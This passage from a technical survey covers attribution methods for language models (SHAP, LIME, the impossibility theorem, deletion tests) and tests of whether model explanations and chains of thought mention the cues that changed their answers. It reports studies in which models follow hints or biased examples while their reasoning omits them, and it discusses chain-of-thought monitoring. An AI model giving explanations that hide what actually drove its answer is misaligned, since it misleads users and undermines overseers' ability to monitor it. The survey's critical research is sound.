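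The scores now also depend on a second model, the helper. Switching the helper from Claude to GPT-4.1 lowered the score for film reviews from 0.681 to 0.578, even though the classifiers being explained were the same. Mihaila and colleagues also tested an earlier method in which a language model freely paraphrases the whole text. This method failed to produce valid explanations for 86% of the hate speech examples, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases. An analyst who gets an odd result from such a method has to consider whether the classifier or the helper caused it.

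### When the output is free text

With a classifier, LIME uses the class probability for each shortened text. If the model writes an answer instead, the analyst has to choose a number to represent it, as with Shapley values, and decide which part of the answer to explain. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) applies a variant of LIME to Flan-T5-Large, a model that answers questions in text, and compares several such numbers, including the log probability of the original answer and automatic text-similarity scores.

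In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) explain one chosen sentence of a response at a time. They delete whole sentences of the prompt instead of words, which leaves fewer parts to score and keeps each remaining sentence grammatical. One of their two versions of LIME measures how much the log probability of the chosen sentence falls after the deletions. The other, which doesn't need probabilities, has the model write a new response to each shortened prompt and measures how much the response has degraded.

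They tested both on short biographies that Llama-3.1-8B wrote from lists of facts. They ran the model with only the prompt sentences that LIME had scored as important, then with only the others, and measured how well each new text preserved the chosen sentence. For the version without probabilities, the important sentences scored higher than the others by 0.13 on whether the new text logically implied the chosen sentence, 0.30 on similarity of meaning, and 0.42 on log probability. Randomly selected sentences scored lower than the remaining ones on all three measures. However, the random selections were deliberately sparse and usually left most of the facts in the other group, so they are a weak baseline.

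The test of implication avoids a weakness of word counts, which barely change when a "not" is added. But Rezaee and colleagues discard the "neutral" label, leaving only implication and contradiction. If a shortened prompt leads the model to write a biography that never mentions the person's birthplace, neither label fits, and the score is weak evidence of what happened to that fact.

They did not run LIME on single words for comparison, so their results don't show that sentences are the better unit. For a prompt of about 15 sentences, LIME used 1,000 runs to fit the surrogate for each explanation, while deleting each sentence once takes about 16 runs. On the implication test, the version of LIME that uses log probabilities reached a difference of 0.149, compared with 0.123 for deleting each sentence once.

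## Whether attribution scores predict the effect of changing the input

Most people who look at SHAP or LIME scores want to use them as predictions. They take a high score to mean that the model's output depends on that part of the prompt, and a score near zero to mean that changing that part would make no difference. "Not bad" is an exception, because the Shapley value of "bad" is −0.1 but deleting the word lowers the output by 0.6. We can't tell from an invented example how common such exceptions are, or whether a more careful reading of the scores would avoid them.

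*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that for a large family of methods, no way of reading the scores is reliable for every model. As an example of such a reading, it cites researchers who used Shapley values to study eligibility rules for cancer trials and concluded that rules with values close to zero had no effect on the trials' survival results.

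### The impossibility theorem

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input to explain, and $\Phi_j$ the score of feature $j$. Let $\mu$ be the baseline, the input or distribution of inputs with which the method compares $x$. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

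$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,\mu,x) = f(x) - E_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

This is the efficiency axiom for Shapley values under another name. Linearity concerns models that are a sum of separate functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f^{(j)}(x_j)$, with one function for each feature. A method is linear if each feature then gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model:

$$\Phi_j(f,\mu,x) = \Phi(f^{(j)},\mu_j,x_j)$$

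SHAP has both properties when it uses the interventional value function. So does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to $x$. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but leave the proof to future work. LIME is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

They treat the user as someone who has to choose between two hypotheses about the model from the scores alone. Suppose she wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the output of a loan model. Any rule she might use is a function $h$ that takes the scores and returns the probability that she answers "lower". The rule's specificity is its lowest chance of being right among all the models whose output rises, and its sensitivity is its lowest chance of being right among all those whose output falls. A perfect rule has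 1 for both. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "lower" gives 0 and 1. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method and any rule,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

so no rule beats guessing on this measure.

The theorem assumes that the feature can take a range of values around $x_j$ and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that, for every behaviour the user is considering inside the neighbourhood, the class of possible models includes one that behaves that way there and follows straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

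The proof constructs two models that behave differently near $x$ but get the same score. In the example below, the applicant's income is 30 (in thousands), the baseline is a single applicant with an income of 50, and both models are linear between the values shown.

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −5 | +5 |
| 30 (the applicant) | 0 | 0 |
| 35 | +5 | −5 |
| 50 (the baseline) | −10 | −10 |

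Completeness gives income a score of 0 − (−10) = +10 in both models. If the models have other features that contribute nothing, linearity keeps the score at +10. But raising the applicant's income to 35 raises A's output by 5 and lowers B's by 5. A rule that uses only the scores must predict "lower" with the same probability $\tau$ for both models, so it is correct with probability $\tau$ for B and $1-\tau$ for A. These probabilities add up to 1. Changing the output at 50 could also give either model any other score without changing its behaviour between 25 and 35.

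Specificity and sensitivity are worst cases, so the theorem doesn't rule out that the scores work well for the models that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues considered simple models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a bell curve. They proved, assuming the baseline's average is zero, that the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the slope at $x = 1$ between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but none on text. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the direction in which the output changed, or whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did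 well on images.

This theorem limits what users can infer from attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. Later papers have described it wrongly. Sarpong and Commey write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Caraker and colleagues prove a different theorem, about retraining. Two models trained on the same data from different random starting points can rank correlated features in opposite orders, so no complete ranking can be faithful to each model and also stay the same across them. That matters less to someone who wants an explanation of one fixed language model.

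### Words that are present or absent

Bilodeau and colleagues prove the theorem for continuous inputs, such as incomes or pixel brightness. They say the same argument would work for discrete inputs with more than a few values, but they don't give that proof. When an analyst computes Shapley values for a prompt, each part is either present or absent. The proof depends on adjusting the model at feature values the user isn't asking about, but a question about deletion involves both values, so there are none left to adjust. For a prompt with a single part, the score equals the effect of deleting it.

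With more parts, Shapley values can still mislead, because they also depend on the outputs for other shortened prompts. The effect of deleting a part from the full prompt has a weight of $1/n$ in that part's Shapley value, where $n$ is the number of parts. For "bad" in "not bad", that weight is a half, and the other half goes to the word's effect on its own. If the model's output for "bad" alone were −0.6 instead of −0.8 and the other three outputs stayed the same, the Shapley value of "bad" would be zero, although deleting the word would still lower the output by 0.6. If the output for "bad" alone were +1.0, the Shapley value would be +0.8. The same deletion effect is compatible with any Shapley value if nothing restricts how the model responds to fragments.

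A word with a score of zero can still have an effect, but for prompts this follows from the Shapley formula rather than from the theorem. How often it matters depends on how strongly the parts of the prompt interact.

Replacing a word is closer to the situation in the theorem. Deletion-based scores for "not bad" come from running the model on "not bad", "not", "bad" and the empty text, so they contain no information about "not poor" unless one assumes that the model treats similar words similarly. That assumption is often reasonable, but it comes from the analyst's knowledge of language models, not from the scores.

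### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues also have a positive result. If the user can say exactly what she wants to know, she can run the model on changed inputs and look. They analyse the question of whether moving a feature within a range of width $\delta$ ever raises the output by at least $\varepsilon$. Assume that the output can't change by more than $L$ per unit of the feature. Then, if the output does reach $\varepsilon$ somewhere, it must also be above its starting level over a stretch of width $2\varepsilon/L$ around that point, and a random test value has a chance of $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$ of landing there. (The chance is lower if the peak is close to the edge of the range.) The user tests $n$ random values and reports an effect if any of them raises the output. She never reports an effect that isn't there, and she finds a real one with probability

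$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, a range of 5% and an effect of 1%, each run has a 0.4 chance of finding the effect, so five runs find it about 92% of the time. Varying many features together takes far more runs. With ten features, the chance per run falls to $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 10,000, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 runs are needed for a sensitivity of about 90%.

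An analyst can often answer a question about a prompt in fewer runs by editing the prompt than by computing attribution scores. She needs only two runs, one with a sentence and one without, to learn whether deleting it changes the logit difference between two answers. If she wants to know whether a refusal depends on the mention of a demographic group, she can write twenty versions of the request that mention other groups or none, and count the refusals. She gets a direct answer from these runs, whereas SHAP would use hundreds of runs on fragments she doesn't care about. Attribution scores are more useful when she doesn't yet have a question. In a prompt of 3,000 words, they can help her choose which passages to test.

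### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers who compare attribution methods usually do something similar on a larger scale. In a deletion test, they remove the tokens with the highest scores and measure how far the output falls. In an insertion test, they start from an empty or masked text and add tokens back, highest score first, to see how quickly the output recovers. Studies of language models often report two related quantities. If $m$ is the model's output for the answer it gave, $x$ the full text and $r$ the highest-scoring tokens, they are:

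$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness measures how much the output falls when we remove the tokens an explanation ranks highest, and sufficiency measures how much it falls when we keep only those tokens. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency value. For "not bad", Shapley values rank "not" first. Removing "not" lowers the output from +0.4 to −0.8, so comprehensiveness is 1.2. Keeping only "not" lowers it to −0.2, so sufficiency is 0.6. A method that ranked "bad" first would do worse on both measures, with a comprehensiveness of 0.6 and a sufficiency of 1.2.

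These tests do check whether the ranking predicts the effect of removing tokens. But they run the model on unnatural text, which is also the main weakness of the methods they evaluate. The problem is especially severe in the sufficiency test, because a few high-scoring words from a long review hardly ever form a sentence. A method that computes its scores by deleting words also has an advantage in a test that deletes words, because its scores already reflect how the model responds to broken text. Doing well on the test is therefore weak evidence about how the model processes ordinary prompts.

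Redundant information distorts these tests, as it does leave-one-out scores. When either a rash or a fever is enough for a diagnosis, removing only one leaves the diagnosis unchanged, so a ranking that correctly puts both at the top scores badly. Removing several tokens together reduces this problem but makes the text less natural.

One way to avoid unnatural inputs is to retrain the model. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a test called Remove and Retrain, in which researchers retrain the model on data without the features that an explanation marked as important. The shortened texts are therefore normal inputs for the new model. However, the new model can learn to rely on words that the original ignored, so its performance shows how much information the remaining words carry, not what the original model used. Retraining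 a large language model for each attribution method would also be far too expensive.

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs avoid the problem during the original training. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns to fill in masked tokens, with the share of masked tokens varying from none to all. The model therefore treats a mask as a position it has no information about, and a prompt with half its tokens masked resembles its training data. This is an advantage for deletion tests on such models, but most language models learn by predicting the next token and have no equivalent marker. Training with masks also doesn't remove interactions between words, so a single score per word can still misstate the effect of a deletion.

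Researchers also have many such tests to choose from and little guidance on which to trust. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares the metrics on tabular data, and Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is most faithful.

### When methods disagree

Many people use several methods to get around the weaknesses of any one. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 22 said they almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction. Twenty-one had often seen the methods disagree. They rarely compared the raw numbers, which they knew were on different scales. They considered two methods to disagree when the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One data scientist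 had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against the denial in another.

Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into measures and applied them to six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP and four based on gradients. Their text experiment used an LSTM that sorted news items by topic. For each item, they compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest, which is a quarter of the average item's length. For most pairs of methods, the two lists had the same word in fewer than 10% of the 11 positions. Over all the words, LIME's rankings correlated with those of the other methods at 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's at 0.2 to 0.4.

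The figure for matching positions overstates the disagreement. If the last word in a list of 11 moves to the top, the other ten stay in the same order, but no position matches the original list. The correlations measure agreement better, and they are low enough to matter. Results also depended heavily on what counted as a feature. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Gradient methods scored single pixels, and the correlation between two of them, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, was 0.001.

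Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and engineers conflicting explanations of the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as always choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For "bad" in "not bad", SHAP gives −0.1 and LIME with a very narrow kernel gives +0.6, and both scores are correct because they measure different things. The LIME score is the better one for predicting what happens if the word is deleted. The practitioners had trouble choosing between the methods because they didn't have a precise enough question. Developers can also deliberately build models for which these methods give misleading scores.

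### When methods agree

Agreement between explanation methods doesn't necessarily mean that they are right. For a linear model, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input reduce to the same formula, so they agree perfectly whatever the scores are used for. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem (2023)* treats the amount of disagreement between methods as something developers can control in training, so agreement may also reflect how a model was trained. Such training might produce a simpler model that is easier to explain, but the agreement alone wouldn't establish that.

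Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attribution methods are more accurate about effects inside a language model when they agree with each other. They used GPT-2 Small and single-sentence film reviews. They split the residual stream after layer 7 into 32,768 features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. They recorded these features at the last token of each review and trained two probes to predict its sentiment from them. A linear probe used all the features and was right about 76% of the time. A small neural network used only the 116 features that had a nonzero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of sentences, and it was right about 74% of the time.

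They then scored each feature's contribution to the probe's output with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input. For the network probe, the rankings of the 116 features agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.42 between SHAP and gradient × input, 0.62 between SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and 0.80 between the two gradient methods.

To measure the features' effects, Xie and Al-Moubayed increased one feature at a time at the last token, ran the rest of GPT-2, and recorded the change in the logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful". The size of a feature's SHAP score, averaged over 2,000 sentences, had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of its effect for the linear probe and 0.28 for the network. Both correlations were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The sign of the score did not predict the direction of the effect, with correlations of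 −0.05 and −0.16. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the comparison on ten random samples of 20 features, no result remained significant after correction.

The choice of background sentences helps explain why the SHAP scores failed to predict the direction of the effects. For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its probe weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activation in the 2,000 sentences and its mean in 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so this difference is mostly sampling noise, and so is the sign of the score. The raw weights don't depend on the difference, and their correlation with the direction of the effects was 0.41.

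Scores for single sentences are a fairer test because they reflect a real difference from the background. Xie and Al-Moubayed set active features to zero one at a time in 100 sentences. With the linear probe, the correlation between SHAP scores and effects was 0.20 for size and 0.14 for direction. With the network, it was 0.08 and 0.09. These correlations are positive but too weak to predict the effect of removing any one feature.

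They also made changes whose effect on sentiment they knew in advance. They deleted the only sentiment word from some sentences and added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to neutral ones. They then checked whether the features that changed had higher scores than randomly chosen ones. The last three columns of the table give the probability that a changed feature scores higher, so chance is 0.5.

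| Edit | Logit difference moved the expected way | SHAP for the sentence | SHAP averaged over sentences | Probe weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment word deleted | 77% | 0.520 | 0.509 | 0.503 |
| Sentiment clause added | 70% | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.610 |

Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence better than its absence. They suggest that deleting a word changes many features, each by too little to detect. But the added clause always came at the end of the sentence, next to the token where they read the features, while a deleted word could be anywhere. Distance from that token might explain much of the difference.

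The averaged scores are the same for every sentence, yet they did as well as scores computed for the sentence itself. The 0.792 may therefore mean only that some features are generally more active or more closely related to sentiment, and that an added sentiment clause tends to change those features.

A larger reservation about the whole study is that the scores explain the probes, while the effects are changes in GPT-2's own output. The researchers chose this deliberately, because people who interpret such features want to know about the language model. But a probe can predict sentiment from a feature that GPT-2 doesn't use when it chooses between "wonderful" and "awful", and a high SHAP score for that feature would be correct for the probe. For the linear probe, a feature's SHAP score in a sentence is exactly the change in the probe's output from setting the feature to its background average.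 So the weak correlations for that probe can't come from errors in how SHAP scores the probe, and must come at least partly from differences between the probe and GPT-2.

The study is still good evidence that agreement between methods cannot replace an intervention. All three methods explained the same probe, so even if they agreed closely, they would share any error that came from using the probe in place of GPT-2. A test could separate this error from the methods' own errors by computing the scores for GPT-2's logit difference itself and comparing them with the effects of the same interventions.

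## Whether a model's own explanation mentions what changed its answer

SHAP and LIME give the user a list of numbers to interpret. Asking the model why it gave an answer is much easier. The reply is in ordinary sentences and can refer to things that a score per word cannot express, such as a rule of grammar or a step in a calculation. To test whether the reply is true, researchers change something in the prompt, measure the effect on the answer, and check whether the explanation mentions the change.

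### Before the answer or after it

A model writes a chain of thought before its answer and a post-hoc explanation after it. Each token can depend only on the text before it, so an explanation written after the answer "Yes" cannot have affected that answer. A chain of thought is part of the input from which the model computes its answer, so a different chain of thought might have led to "No".

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence the answer, but doesn't always. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that the answer may already be fixed before the model writes any reasoning. In that case, the chain of thought has no more effect on the answer than an explanation written afterwards.

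In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) distinguish causal faithfulness (whether the answer depends on the reasoning text) from explanatory faithfulness (whether the text correctly describes what led to the answer). A post-hoc explanation can be correct without having caused the answer. If a model attributes its refusal to a word in the request, and the refusal disappears when we delete that word, the explanation was right about the word. A chain of thought can also determine the answer but misdescribe what led to it. For example, a user's stated opinion may lead the model to write one-sided reasoning that produces the user's preferred answer without mentioning the opinion.

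### What training rewards

Developers train chat models to predict text that people wrote, and then to give replies that people rate as helpful. Raters can't see the computation behind an answer, so they can't reward an accurate report of it. If another reason sounds better than the actual cause of an answer, the training favours that reason. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that models tend to agree with their users, which makes the explanations even more convincing. Asking for an explanation can also change how accurately a model answers, so the request may alter the decision it is meant to explain.

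Herrewijnen and colleagues also claim that a model has no access to the process that generates its outputs. This is too strong for a transformer. While it writes an explanation, its attention heads can still take some information from the vectors it computed when it produced the answer. But ordinary training does nothing to make the model report this information accurately.

Convincing and accurate explanations don't conflict on every question. Siegel and colleagues note that a model that does well on common-sense tasks probably relies on much the same reasons that people would accept. The conflict is more likely when the real cause of an answer is one that raters would object to, such as an applicant's gender.

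Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, tested whether the words in a question that most influence a model's answer also most influence its explanation. Two Llama models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions and then wrote five explanations of each answer. The researchers used LIME to score how much each word of the question contributed to the log probability of the answer and of each explanation. On one set of common-sense questions, the word rankings for answers and explanations had an average correlation of only 0.18 for the larger model, with averages of 0.05 for the worst of the five explanations and 0.32 for the best. The rankings matched no better when the answer was correct than when it was wrong.

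That is only weak evidence that the explanations were inaccurate. A question word can score highly just because it affected the phrasing, as with other scores based on the log probability of a whole text. The result also depends heavily on the attribution method, and the average correlation was 0.42 with a version of Integrated Gradients in place of LIME.

### The mention test

A more direct test uses a cue that the experimenter adds to the prompt:

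1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Insert a cue, such as an extra word or a hint, and ask again in a new session.
3. If the answer has changed, check whether the new explanation mentions the cue.

Siegel and colleagues ran this test by inserting single words. In one example, a text described an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and Qwen2.5-72B had to judge whether it followed that the man was outdoors. The model gave "neutral", meaning the text didn't settle the matter, a probability of 99.8%. When the researchers inserted "greyish" before "building", it gave 93.8% to the answer that he was outdoors. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and it didn't mention the colour. In another example, inserting "exultantly" also changed the answer, and the explanation did mention that word.

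When an intervention changes the model's answer, the experimenter knows one cause of its answer to that prompt. The model's explanation is incomplete if it omits this cause, and may still omit others if it mentions it.

The simplest score is the share of answer-changing cues that the explanations mention. A model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole prompt in every explanation, which would tell the reader nothing. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count how often explanations mention words that changed nothing. Their Phi-CCT (the CCT is an earlier "correlational counterfactual test" that also uses the model's probabilities) is the correlation between whether a cue changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Suppose that an experimenter inserts 1,000 words, with these results:

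| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Answer unchanged | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The correlation is the difference between the products of the two diagonals, divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

$$\phi = \frac{60\cdot 720 - 40\cdot 180}{\sqrt{100\cdot 900\cdot 240\cdot 760}} \approx 0.28$$

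If the explanations mentioned 24% of the words in both rows, the correlation would be zero.

Phi-CCT tends to favour short explanations. A terser model might mention only 30 of the 100 words that changed its answer and 18 of the 900 that didn't. Its Phi-CCT would be 0.39, higher than the other model's 0.28, even though it leaves out 70 of the words that mattered and the other model left out 40. Words that change nothing are so common that mentioning them lowers the score more than omitting the ones that matter. Siegel and colleagues saw this effect with Qwen2.5-72B, which scored better when they asked it for concise explanations. On one dataset, only 1.4% of the inserted words had changed its answer.

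The score also depends on how often the cues change the answer. If the answer had changed in 500 of the 1,000 cases, and the model had still mentioned 60% of the words that mattered and 20% of the others, Phi-CCT would be 0.41, even though the model's reporting would be no better than in the table.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* therefore proposes another score, F-AUROC. The researchers ask the model for explanations of several lengths. For each length, they plot the share of influential words that the explanations mention against the share of irrelevant words they mention. F-AUROC is the area under the curve. It ranges from 0.5 for explanations that carry no information about influence to 1 for perfect ones, and it doesn't depend on how common influential words are.

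Other ways of counting can make a model look faithful just because its answers rarely change. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a score equal to 1 minus the share of all cases in which the answer changed and the explanation omitted the cue. A model that never mentions the cue still scores 0.98 if only 2% of its answers change. The paper therefore also reports how often the explanation mentions the cue when the answer changed.

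Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models with between 500 million and 72 billion parameters. Within each family of models, larger ones generally did better, and all the scores rose with accuracy on the task. The tasks tested common sense and the inserted words were randomly chosen adjectives and adverbs, so nothing about them would push a model toward some other explanation. Software counted a mention whenever the inserted word or a form of it appeared in the explanation, even if the explanation didn't treat the word as a reason.

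### Hints toward an answer

The best-known experiments use cues that point to a particular answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and others (2023) put biased examples before a question, such as solved questions that all had the same option as the answer. According to Lanham and colleagues, the models' answers followed the bias, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and never mentioned the examples. This showed that a chain of thought can be misleading, under conditions chosen to reveal this.

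Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic gave such models hints and found that the models did not always mention the hints they used. The researchers still thought that chains of thought were useful for spotting unwanted behaviour, but not sufficient alone. Chua and Evans (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned hints more often than other models did.

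Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated this kind of experiment with three small models from the Llama and Gemma families. They used three kinds of hint: a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", an answer placed in the prompt as metadata, and black squares that marked the correct option in the examples and the suggested one in the question. Each hint suggested an answer the model had not given before, and they looked only at cases where the model switched to that answer. In every combination of model, hint and dataset, at least 80% of the chains of thought in these cases didn't mention the hint. Almost none mentioned the metadata or black squares. With the reasoning model Qwen3-32B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the share that didn't mention the hint fell as low as 65% on one dataset but was otherwise still high.

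Another language model judged whether each text mentioned the hint, and it was often wrong. Against the researchers' own labels, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Its verdict on any single explanation is therefore unreliable, but the overall rate may be roughly right because false reports and misses nearly cancel. If the judge reports mentions in 14% of the texts, these figures imply a true rate of about 16%.

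### Editing the reasoning

Testing whether a chain of thought mentions what changed the answer doesn't show whether the answer depended on the chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested for that dependence by changing the reasoning and asking for the answer again. They used a 175-billion-parameter chat model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 chains of thought for each question.

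In one experiment, researchers cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. In another, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. One question asked what share of a population own at least four televisions if 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly calculated 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

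The last two columns below summarise how often such changes altered the answer. Zero means the answer never changed, and higher values mean it depended more on the reasoning.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Reasoning cut short | Mistake inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic exam (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
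| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Harder school science (ARC) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Easier school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the three science sets, the complete reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% for algebra. Most of the science explanations therefore accompanied answers the model would have given anyway. On the logic exam, reasoning influenced the answers but raised accuracy by only one point.

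A model that uses its written reasoning may still give the same answer after a mistake is inserted or steps are removed, because it can correct the mistake or work out the missing steps without writing them down. A changed answer shows that the text affected the answer, but the text may still leave out other influences.

Lanham and colleagues also looked for useful computation that isn't visible in the text. They replaced the reasoning with strings of dots, which give the model as many tokens but no content, and accuracy didn't improve. They also had another model reword the reasoning without seeing the question, in case the original wording carried hidden information. Accuracy stayed about the same. For this model, the benefit seems to have come from the ordinary meaning of the reasoning.

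Larger models depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Larger models also depended less on their reasoning in addition problems, and dependence was lower for easier sums. Lanham and colleagues describe larger models as less faithful for this reason, while Siegel and colleagues found them more faithful. The results are compatible because the tests measure different things. A model that can answer an easy question without reasoning will depend little on what it writes, but it may still mention the word that changed its answer.

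### Incomplete or false

Zaman and Srivastava object to treating every omitted hint as evidence of unfaithfulness, because an explanation a few sentences long has to leave out most of a transformer's computation. An explanation that names four real influences and omits a fifth is incomplete but not false.

They support this with other tests on the chains of thought that didn't mention a hint. When they replaced the reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one Llama model with the black squares. They also trained models to forget single steps of their reasoning and checked whether the models' answers without any reasoning changed. For the same Llama model, at least half of the chains of thought they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. These results show that reasoning with no mention of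 the hint is often connected to the answer, but not that it gives an accurate impression of why the model chose it.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the probability that, among $k$ responses that followed the hint, at least one mentioned it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this probability reached nearly 0.9 for the Gemma model at $k = 16$ but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. For metadata and black squares, it hardly rose with $k$. They take the rise as a sign that the explanations are incomplete, and argue that it is inconsistent with faithful responses occurring at random.

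This argument doesn't work, because the probability of at least one mention can never fall as $k$ grows. If each response has an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the probability for 16 responses is

$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$$

A user normally sees one response, which in this example would omit the hint 87% of the time. In the experiment, the Gemma model could sometimes report the professor's opinion, but it rarely mentioned the other hints even over many attempts.

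### How the hint reaches the answer

A hint can affect the answer directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Zaman and Srivastava separated these effects by combining prompts and chains of thought from different runs. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, $c$ and $c_h$ the reasoning the model wrote for each, and $p$ the probability of the hinted answer:

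$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

In an invented example, the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original question and reasoning. Adding the hint while keeping the original reasoning raises it to 0.35, so the direct effect is 0.25. Replacing only the reasoning raises it to 0.40, so the indirect effect is 0.30.

The professor's opinion had an indirect effect reliably different from zero in all three small models, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. Direct effects were mostly larger with metadata, while indirect effects were mostly larger with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that such reasoning isn't purely a justification added after the decision is made.

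The evidence is less favourable than it sounds. Lanham and colleagues observed that their model almost always stated its answer in the final steps of its reasoning. If $c_h$ ends with "so the answer is B", inserting it will raise the probability of B whatever came before. Even if the indirect effect comes entirely from the arguments, it would be large when the hint has slanted the reasoning towards B and that reasoning persuades the model without mentioning the hint. Such an explanation would mislead a reader who wanted to know whether the professor's opinion mattered, even if we call the omission "incomplete".

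### Artificial cues and varying answers

Few users insert "greyish" into a prompt or mark an answer with black squares, so a model's failure to mention such cues may be weak evidence about its ordinary explanations. Siegel and colleagues kept only the 5% of insertions that another model rated most natural, because many of the others produced odd sentences. They also describe work with less artificial changes. Across eight leading models, that work found influences on hiring, loan and university admission decisions that the explanations didn't mention. These included familiar influences such as gender, race and religion, and less expected ones such as fluency in Spanish and the formality of the writing.

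Artificial cues still have an advantage, because the experimenter knows the cue was added and can measure its effect. With an ordinary prompt, nobody has a list of true causes to check the explanation against.

Because answers can vary between runs, a single change of answer doesn't prove that the cue caused it. Siegel and colleagues remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token, but a small change to the input can still change the answer when the top options are almost equally probable. If any adjective before "building" would have had the same effect as "greyish", explaining the answer by the colour would be misleading. An experimenter could check this by inserting several other adjectives in the same place.

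### Explanation and monitoring

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez and others, 2025) and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and others, 2025) disagree less than their titles suggest, though they are often set against each other. The second paper calls the ability to monitor reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity for AI safety". According to Zaman and Srivastava, both papers describe chains of thought as useful for monitoring unwanted behaviour and recommend further checks, including causal tests against the model's internals.

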